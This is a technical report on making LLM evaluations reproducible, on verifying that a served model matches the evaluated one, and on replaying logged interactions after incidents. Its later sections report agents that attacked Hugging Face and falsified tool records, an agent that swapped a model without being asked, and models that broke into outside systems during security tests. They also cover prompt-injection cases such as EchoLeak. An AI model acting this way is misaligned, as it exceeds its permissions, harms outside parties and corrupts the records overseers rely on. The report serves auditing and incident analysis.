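### What serving software offered by late 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, both had a batch-invariant mode by late 2026, and neither turned it on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as still in beta and lists dozens of models that have passed its tests, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* covers answers above temperature zero as well, which a customer can reproduce by sending the same seed.

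These modes do not always produce matching results. Qin and colleagues tested each program with two versions of the attention code. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every test. In the fourth, SGLang with its Triton code, the logits for text the model had just written almost never matched the logits for the same text supplied in a prompt (3 matches in 384). An auditor who feeds a logged answer back to a model to check its probabilities would run into this problem. With Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every kind of test. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list, so this is mainly a warning against relying on the mode for untested models. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and has a formal proof, but it is slower than the standard modes of both programs.

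Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On larger models spread over several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

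Newer designs are much faster. Detent keeps the fast kernels but chooses among them in advance rather than according to the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size during generation. Its throughput is 15–324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) makes only selected requests deterministic. If these results hold up in ordinary use, speed will no longer be a good reason to run evaluations without a deterministic mode.

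Matching tokens still requires the same setup. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the setup, and with some Claude models they can't set the temperature either. They can't expect to get a particular answer again, but they can estimate how often the model gives a certain kind of answer.

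### What changes when the text changes

A model with fixed weights can produce different text when a test is repeated and often still reach the same answer. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using greedy decoding and changing only the server load, which they set at three levels. The text changed on 790 problems, or 60%, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%. The differences can be ignored when measuring the model's overall score, but they matter to anyone investigating one of those 33 problems.

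Small differences have larger effects on agents, because an early change can lead to a different sequence of actions. Even at temperature zero, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested ten times solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of its tasks, depending on the run. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions. Rounding is only part of the cause, since the tools and their timing can vary too.

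A repeatable test can also hide failures. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 at the temperature users get. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), it would most likely refuse every time, and an evaluator could repeat the test indefinitely without seeing the failure. Greedy decoding causes the problem in this case, not deterministic inference in itself, which *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes. With seeded sampling, the evaluator can draw 1,000 varied answers and reproduce each of them.

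### A two-point change on 500 questions

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample of all those the evaluator could have asked. The standard error, which measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's true average, is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the score. If the next version scores 82% on a different set of 500 questions, both scores are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. Two equally good versions would differ by at least two points more than 40% of the time.

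Giving both versions the same questions removes the luck of getting an easier set. The evaluator can then concentrate on the questions where one version succeeded and the other failed. An improvement from 400 to 410 correct answers can come about in many ways, and some are much better evidence than others:

| Newly right | Newly wrong | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap this large between equally good versions |
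|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.7 points | 1% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 points | 10% |
| 70 | 60 | 2.3 points | 43% |

The last column uses the exact McNemar test, which asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven.

In practice, many answers change even when neither version is better, because each answer is partly a matter of chance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the chance in which questions the test contains. Wang finds that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired comparison is usually about the same as that of a single score. Pairing would therefore typically reduce the standard error in this example from 2.5 points to about 1.8, and a two-point change would still be weak evidence that one version is better.

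Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. When Wang used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the data noise was about a sixth as large as the prediction noise. At that ratio, ten answers per question from each version would lower the standard error from 1.8 points to about 0.6. A two-point change would then be more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence, but the evaluator would need 10,000 answers instead of 1,000. The benefit is smaller for versions that differ more in which questions they tend to get wrong.

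Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of prediction noise, because this changes what the test measures. In one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. The scores varied from run to run by about the same amount at both settings.

Even a careful calculation may underestimate the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard error would be between 3.0 and 4.5 points instead of 1.8.

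### Testing a model against itself

Fixed weights remove one source of variation and make the others easier to measure, because an evaluator can run the same model twice and compare the results. Liu and Han did this when they reran agents with nothing changed, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. Any difference between the two sets of results is noise, and evaluators can use its typical size to judge whether a difference between two model versions is worth taking seriously.

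If the weights stay fixed, evaluators can also change one other part of the configuration at a time to find out where the noise comes from. Xin and colleagues changed only the server load, and Thinking Machines Lab changed only the kernels.

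## How to check that the served model is the evaluated one

Researchers who run a model on their own machines know which weights they loaded. Most people reach a model over the internet and have to trust the provider. Providers can save money by serving a quantized copy or a smaller model under the advertised name. More innocently, a provider may reroute requests to another version when the right one is overloaded (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). The problem seems common among resellers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check. One reseller was apparently serving GLM-4-9B, a small open model, as GPT-5.

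### Who can check, and with what

A customer sees the text of the answers and sometimes log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues looked at 11 providers. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while four providers, including Anthropic, returned none.

An outside auditor can do more with a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor can download one. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the developer's official service can be the reference. If the developer is under suspicion, the auditor has no independent reference unless the developer hands over the weights.

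The developer has the weights, logs and intermediate values, and needs the check to catch the developer's own mistakes. *DiFR* cites a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The fault was in the sampling, so comparing weight files would not have revealed it.

Comparing file hashes can confirm that the weights stored on the server are identical to those the evaluators tested, but not that the server runs them unchanged. The server might load a different file, or change the numbers while loading the right one. In the serving program vLLM, for example, a single start-up setting loads a model at 4-bit precision without changing the original file or its hash. A dishonest provider could also send a remote customer the expected hash regardless of which model it serves.

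### Comparing samples of text

Several simple checks work poorly. Cai and colleagues asked models directly about their size or precision and got the right answer less than 5% of the time. Benchmarks barely separate a model from its quantized copy. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the knowledge test MMLU, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Comparing outputs from greedy decoding doesn't help much, because rounding and software differences change the text. Across 100 prompts, no API output exactly matched the output of the same model run locally.

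Comparing the distributions of answers is a better check. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sends the same prompts to the API and the reference model, collects several completions from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

This requires a way to measure how similar two texts are. The most effective measure they tried is related to the Hamming distance and simply counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares three averages of this count:

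MMD = (average within the reference set) + (average within the API set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

Suppose two completions from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from the API, but a reference completion and an API completion match at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the MMD would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues rescale the count, so their values are much smaller.

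Some discrepancy will appear by chance. The auditor can estimate how much with a permutation test, which pools the completions, then splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ. With this threshold, an honest provider has a 5% chance of failing.

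With 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it would catch a typical change of this kind about three times in four.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version, with a 1% significance level, to 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the published weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and eleven matched neither. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say Together did not see the results before publication.

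A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse. On a coding benchmark, the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. An auditor who wants to know whether a changed model is still safe has to run the safety tests on it.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the two models are the same. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy into those of the original, and the MMD test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the copy. That mixture could add as much as 20 percentage points to d in the earlier bound on the failure rate, 3/n + d, far more than the 0.5% in the example. The test is good at catching careless or greedy providers, but passing it does not establish that a precise safety result for the evaluated model also holds for the served one.

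### Ranking answers against the reference

A provider might recognize an audit from its repeated prompts and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that is harder to recognize because it uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the API only once.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the API and 100 from the reference model. The reference model then scores every answer by how far down its list of candidate tokens each token in the answer appears. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.37. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Cramér–von Mises test checks this by measuring the gaps between the sorted ranks and an even spread.

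Zhu and colleagues measured the power of each test, averaged over every share of traffic, from none to all, that a provider might divert to a substitute. For 4-bit copies of three models, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, and it beat the MMD test on all three with the same number of API calls. It scored much higher, 0.86 to 0.90, when the substitute had a hidden system prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training. For 8-bit copies, neither test scored above 0.16. An 8-bit copy may behave almost identically to the original, but these tests are too weak to establish that.

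The comparison also exposed a weakness in matching texts by position. One provider's software dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character, and the MMD test rejected that endpoint in every trial. After the researchers put the space back, the test rejected the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

### Asking for one word

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) uses these biases as a fingerprint. Its full test has ten questions, such as naming a random animal or flipping a coin, each asked in four languages. The auditor asks each question repeatedly and compares the distribution of answers with the evaluated model's reference distribution.

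Bruckner tested this on 165 models. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning a threshold can be set so that 7.3% of endpoints serving the claimed model fail and 7.3% of those serving a different model pass. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the rate was 10.6%.

These rates are good for a check that costs a few cents at most, but they would produce many false positives. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the full set would catch about 93 of them and also wrongly flag about 66 of the other 900. A sensible auditor would use the fingerprint to decide which endpoints to test with a more expensive method. The substitutes in these trials were also entirely different models, which are easier to detect than quantized copies.

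Different providers serving the same model often gave noticeably different answers. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models was much larger than that threshold, so Bruckner overstates the result in describing it as a larger difference than two distinct models typically show. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, gave answers as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. This is a good reason to ask the vendor whether the weights are the same, though it doesn't prove that they are.

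The method needs an immediate answer, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason first. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence of a model's identity in the reasoning summaries that some providers show.

### When a hidden prompt sets off the alarm

Wang and colleagues object that text tests can wrongly indicate that a provider has swapped the model when it has only added a system prompt. They tested five small models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters each, and changed only the system prompt. They tried a single space, a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. In these 15 cases, the MMD test wrongly detected a different model ten times (67%) and the rank test eight times (53%). With the single space, the MMD test rejected three of the five models.

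An auditor can instead offer the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three calendars with different names, and record which one it chooses. With 20 such situations and 50 attempts at each, this test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 checkpoints. In 15 cases with altered system prompts, it wrongly flagged a different model once. The 1,000 requests cost well under a dollar. To avoid detection, a provider that substituted GPT-4o-mini for GPT-4o had to send about half the requests to the real GPT-4o.

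The other tests were wrong if the auditor wants to check only the weights. But if the evaluators tested a whole deployed configuration, a hidden system prompt is a real departure from it, and Wang and colleagues designed their test to ignore such prompts. It is probably best to run both kinds of test. If the text test fails and the tool test passes, the provider has more likely changed the prompt or template than the weights. On nine live endpoints, the MMD test accepted one and the tool test accepted seven, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

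Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and several companies serve it. *DiFR* reports that Moonshot compared these vendors with a reference implementation and found that some reached only 61–72% similarity on coarse statistics about tool calls. That is a large gap for products sold under the same name, and it matters to anyone building an agent on Kimi K2. The figure doesn't show the cause. Either heavy quantization or faulty code for reading the model's tool calls could produce such a gap.

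### Replaying the random choices

Distribution tests need many samples because even the correct model can give many different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* removes most of this variation by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. Its main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how vLLM and many other serving programs sample tokens. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit, then picks the token with the highest total. With this distribution, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

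The verifier takes the provider's finished text, runs the reference model over it and generates the same random numbers from the seed. The score for each position is

score = max over i of (ℓ_i + T·g_i) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

where ℓ is a token's logit, g is its Gumbel noise, T is the temperature and c is the token that the provider claims to have sampled. The first term is the best noisy logit the verifier can find, and the second is that of the claimed token.

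Suppose token A has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.8, and token B has a logit of 1.8 and noise of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the noisy logits are 2.3 for A and 2.0 for B, so the verifier would pick A. The score is 0 if the provider reports A, and 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 if it reports B.

The verifier averages scores over many tokens because a single score of 0.3 is suspicious but not conclusive. Servers round differently, so an honest provider's output occasionally differs from the verifier's. In the experiments, over 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.12 when the provider was honest, while about one in a hundred scored above 1.04 when it secretly used a 4-bit copy.

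Detection results are reported as AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from the unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from the original with an AUC above 0.999. A stricter measure, which counts only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and essentially perfect at 1,000. These results suggest that a few hundred tokens are usually enough to detect 4-bit quantization, and that a thousand are enough to detect it reliably.

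Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. It took thousands of tokens to detect that the model's working memory of earlier tokens was stored at 8-bit precision. When the honest baseline included different kinds of GPU, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens.

This method is harder to cheat than a distribution test. A provider can pass a test based on average likelihood by serving a quantized model and adjusting the temperature until its tokens look as likely, on average, as those of the original. But this adjustment does not make the tokens match the ones determined by the shared seed. The check also takes little compute, because a model can process a finished text all at once, typically three to five times as fast as it could write it, and a verifier only has to check a random sample of answers.

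The provider has to accept a seed and disclose how its sampling code uses it. The verifier also needs the weights, so ordinary customers of closed models can't run the check. *DiFR* did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

At temperature zero no seed is needed, so anyone can already check open models this way. In November 2025, *DiFR* replayed about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's were close to an 8-bit one, matching the precision each had advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could beat this check by using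 the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Fingerprinting the activations

When two models choose the same token but have slightly different activations, that token gives Token-DiFR no evidence of the difference. Activation-DiFR compares the activations directly. A modern model produces thousands of activation values for each token, which would be a lot to send, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix that it shares with the verifier. This compresses them to as few as two numbers while roughly preserving distances. The verifier applies the same matrix to the reference model's activations and measures the distance between the results.

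This method needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. It doesn't require a shared sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to record and send the fingerprints.

Matching activation fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated the text. A provider could generate an answer with another model, or write it by hand, then run the right model over it to get valid fingerprints. *DiFR* argues that the need to do this removes the financial incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to pay for the right model's computation. Some incentive may remain, since processing a finished text costs less than generating it. Removing the financial incentive also doesn't stop an attacker who wants to insert a particular answer. Token-DiFR is the better choice for safety checks against such an attacker, and it can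 run alongside activation fingerprints.

### Proofs that need no reference model

Customers of closed models can't check an answer by rerunning the model, because they don't have the weights. The provider can give them a cryptographic proof instead. It publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights, and then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt and seed. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

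These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. According to *DiFR*, the 2024 system zkLLM took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In March 2026, *NanoZK* still measured proofs of complete layers only on very small models and estimated the time for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

In *Sable* (November 2026), Solberg proved the computation for a 4,096-token sequence through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. The proof cost 6.4 cents and took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

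Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so the system suits open models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when it handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token, and the system does not check random sampling. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped.

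Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only integers, because ordinary rounding makes exact proofs impractical. The integer version is a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, its benchmark scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. A proof therefore connects an answer to an evaluation only if the evaluators tested the integer version. Similar benchmark scores don't justify skipping those tests, because small changes can matter a lot for rare failures.

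A provider can prove a random sample of its answers instead of every one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that cheating to save money pays only if it affects a substantial share of requests. If a provider cheats on 5% of them, 100 random checks will miss it only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). At Sable's speed, proving one request in a thousand would add about 4–5% to the computation. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Random checks would rarely catch someone who altered a handful of answers for one targeted user, which may be the more serious safety risk.

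### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model service this way. The protected program hashes the weights as it loads them and will not serve a model under a given name if the hash has changed. Because the same program checks the weights and runs them, the check applies to the weights in use, which an ordinary file hash cannot guarantee.

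A customer can then confirm that a closed model's weights have not changed since last month, without seeing them. To confirm that the evaluators tested these weights, the customer also needs an evaluation report that gives the hash of the weights they tested.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a small model, Llama-3-8B, on one GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 943 tokens per second and the ordinary one 971, a loss of about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. These figures may not hold for a frontier model spread over many GPUs.

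The customer has to trust the chip maker and the serving program, and the program should be open to inspection. An attestation shows which program ran, but even a protected program can contain a sampling bug or load a hidden system prompt.

| Check | What a pass supports | Reported cost | Whom the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of text | The answers resemble the reference model's | Under a dollar per audit | Whoever supplies the reference |
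| Replay with a shared seed | These weights and sampling settings produced the tokens, apart from small deviations | One pass through the model for each answer checked | A verifier who holds the weights |
| Activation fingerprints | Someone ran these weights over the text | The same, plus extra data from the provider | A verifier who holds the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | An integer version of the model produced exactly this answer | 41–50 times the serving time in Sable | The cryptography and the checking software |
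| Secure hardware | A known program loaded weights with a known hash | 3–15% of throughput in one test | The chip maker and whoever inspected the program |

For closed models, secure hardware currently looks like the most practical option, since its overhead is low enough to use on all traffic and it does not expose the weights. Proofs give a stronger guarantee but are still best for spot checks. Both need the provider's cooperation. Without it, customers can only compare samples of text.

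### If the weights change in service

All of these checks compare the server with a fixed reference, which goes out of date the first time the weights are updated in service. Even light training can trigger a detection. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on code and tested it with Wikipedia passages, and the MMD test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. The test does not show whether anyone approved the training.

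If a model learns from its users, its developer has to issue a new reference with every update, or authorized learning will look like substitution. A dishonest provider could also blame any failed test on learning. To prevent this, the developer could publish a signed record of each update with the hash of the new weights, the time they went live and the evaluations they passed. Each answer would also need a version number, because a day-long audit could otherwise mix answers from several versions, and the auditor wouldn't know which reference applied to each answer.

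The work needed to make a new reference depends on the method. Hashing a file is quick, and collecting new text samples takes little effort. Commitments for cryptographic proofs can take much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to the weights of models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 130 billion parameters would take about five hours, as long as Cursor's fastest release cycle for Composer. Bruckner notes that behavioral fingerprints also need refreshing after updates.

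If models learned separately for each user, every customer would need a separate reference. The developer might be the only party able to keep them all, and customers would then have to trust its word again.

A signed record would also help expose unauthorized changes. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that an AI agent had replaced an open-weight model without being asked to. A server that loads only weights whose hashes appear in the signed record would reject such a replacement, as long as the agent cannot sign new entries or change the program that checks the hashes.

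## Replaying logged interactions on archived checkpoints after an incident

If an assistant gives a customer dangerous advice and its operator has kept the conversation and the weights, an investigator can rerun the model on that conversation. The investigator will usually want to know whether this model produced the reply, how often it would do so in the same situation, and which part of the deployed configuration caused it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

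*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into system factors (such as training, the system prompt and the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent read) and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an instruction. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described what happened but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway, and these failures need different fixes.

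### What the operator has to log

| What to log | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full context, including the system prompt, loaded memory and the model's reasoning | Any token in it may have affected the reply |
| Tool calls and results, and the tool's state before and after | The tool may behave differently by the time of the replay |
| Approvals, and a time for each action | To establish the order of events and who permitted them |
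| Prompt and harness versions | To see how the software assembled the context |
| Sampling settings and random seed | To repeat the model's random choices |
| Checkpoint hash, and the router's decision | To know which weights answered |
| Serving-stack version, type of chip and, ideally, batch size | Some faults occur only on certain servers or under certain loads |

Most of this list follows Ezell and colleagues, who ask for the exact model version and runtime environment. Recording a hash and a batch size makes these more precise. For agents, it also helps to label each entry with the component that produced it (benchmark, scaffold or model), a distinction taken from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

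Actual logs often lack details needed for replay. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. When Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Most transcripts also lacked small pieces of activity, and in about 7% of transcripts agents had falsified some tool records, apparently as experiments.

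One defense against log tampering is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks every link after it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes hash-chained records for agent harnesses. A chain protects against later editing, but if an agent has tampered with the tool itself, the log will preserve a false result. The software that records tool results therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it.

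Privacy limits how much interaction data an operator can keep, and for how long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detected policy violations, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. A month can be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered an incident from the previous January while gathering old evaluation transcripts. These transcripts came from the company's own test runs, which are much easier to keep than customers' conversations.

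*Chronicle* (2026), a replay tool for testing agents, removes secrets and personal data before it writes a recording, while preserving the structure that its tests check. This is sensible for routine testing, but an investigator who replays a redacted conversation gives the model a different context from the original. One of Anthropic's experiments, described below, suggests that changing a name can be enough to change what a model does.

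### Four ways to use a log and a checkpoint

To replay an interaction exactly, an investigator loads the checkpoint on the same serving stack, supplies the same context, settings and seed, and compares the output tokens with the log. If a long reply matches, that is strong evidence that these weights produced it. A mismatch is weaker evidence that they didn't, because rounding on a busy server can change the text. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reports how often a replayed agent chooses the same action as in the log, and finds that a local model replays exactly when it has a fixed seed and handles one request at a time.

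The investigator can also score the logged reply instead of generating a new one. Running the checkpoint on the logged prompt and reply gives the probability of each token in the reply, and the sum of the logarithms is the log probability of the whole text. Suppose a 200-token reply averages −0.5 per token under one checkpoint and −0.7 under another. The totals are −100 and −140, so the first checkpoint was e^40 times as likely to produce exactly that text. Scoring can expose a faulty sampler if the log contains a token that the settings should have excluded. But it is a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves, because this exact text had a probability of only e^−100 even under the first checkpoint, and the model could have given the same bad advice in many other words.

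To estimate that frequency, the investigator resamples, which means running the same context many times with different seeds and counting the harmful replies. Then the investigator changes one part of the configuration at a time and counts again. In this invented example, a company had recently released a new checkpoint and added a line to its system prompt:

| Configuration | Harmful replies in 1,000 | 95% interval for the true rate |
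|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint, full prompt | 12 | 0.6% to 2.1% |
| Old checkpoint, full prompt | 1 | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| New checkpoint, without the new line | 2 | 0.02% to 0.7% |

The model gives a harmful reply in this situation about 1.2% of the time, so the incident was not a one-off. If the two checkpoints were equally prone to harm, a split as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. If the prompt line had no effect, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

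Most of the harm came from the new weights and the line together, since either one without the other did little harm. To divide the responsibility between them, the investigator needs a fourth run, of the old checkpoint without the line. Suppose that run also gives 1 harmful reply in 1,000. Switching to the new weights then adds 1 harmful reply per 1,000 without the line and 11 with it, an average of 6. Adding the line contributes 0 with the old weights and 10 with the new, an average of 5. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the total increase of 11. Deleting the line would remove most of the harm while the company works on the weights.

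The 1.3% figure applies only if the investigator suspected that line from the start. Someone who removed 40 lines in turn could have up to about a one-in-four chance of seeing a drop this large by luck, so they should repeat the test on fresh samples before blaming the line.

### Which step of an agent's run to blame

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and often an earlier step makes the damage likely before a later one causes it. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides to pay, sends the money and tells the customer. The call to the refund tool did the harm, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier. Asking another language model to find the faulty step in the transcript works badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

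Shah instead resamples a single step and lets the agent continue from there, many times over. An early step can look important because restarting there also gives the agent another chance at the later decision that caused the failure, so Shah picks the latest step at which a fresh choice still significantly changes the outcome. The same software can replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model partway through, and it calculates Shapley values for failures that need two bad steps. It found the planted causes in small synthetic cases. That test is necessary, but finding the cause of a failure in a real agent with a long history is much harder.

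Resampling has also changed the interpretation of real incidents. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic resampled from that point, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of the runs, which made the original stop less reassuring than it had first looked.

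When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the rate fell to zero. Inserting a statement that the situation was real into the model's reasoning raised the rate to 100%. A neutral insertion raised it to 14%, which is a fairer baseline for the 100%. An investigator who edits a model's reasoning needs a neutral insertion as a control, because any inserted text can affect the result.

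For another incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, the experiments tested whether the model had failed to recognize that a company was real or had wrongly assumed it had permission to act. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was real made almost no difference (67%). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had therefore already recognized that the company was real, and its error was about permission.

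These reruns began partway through a transcript, so the model may have been continuing a pattern set by its earlier misbehavior. Comparisons between checkpoints have the same problem. Anthropic ran newer models from the same points and most often saw better behavior, but cautions that the newer models were continuing another model's actions. A newer model might never have reached that point, or might have reached it by a different route. This matters less in a short chat, where the whole context may be one question from a customer.

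### Claude's three faults in August and September 2025

A replay can fail to reproduce an incident even when it uses the same weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a period when users received worse answers because of faults in the software and servers that ran Claude.

The first fault began on August 5, 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in load balancing made the problem much worse. At the peak, in one hour on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so their later messages tended to go to the same server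 as the first. Misrouting was much rarer on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

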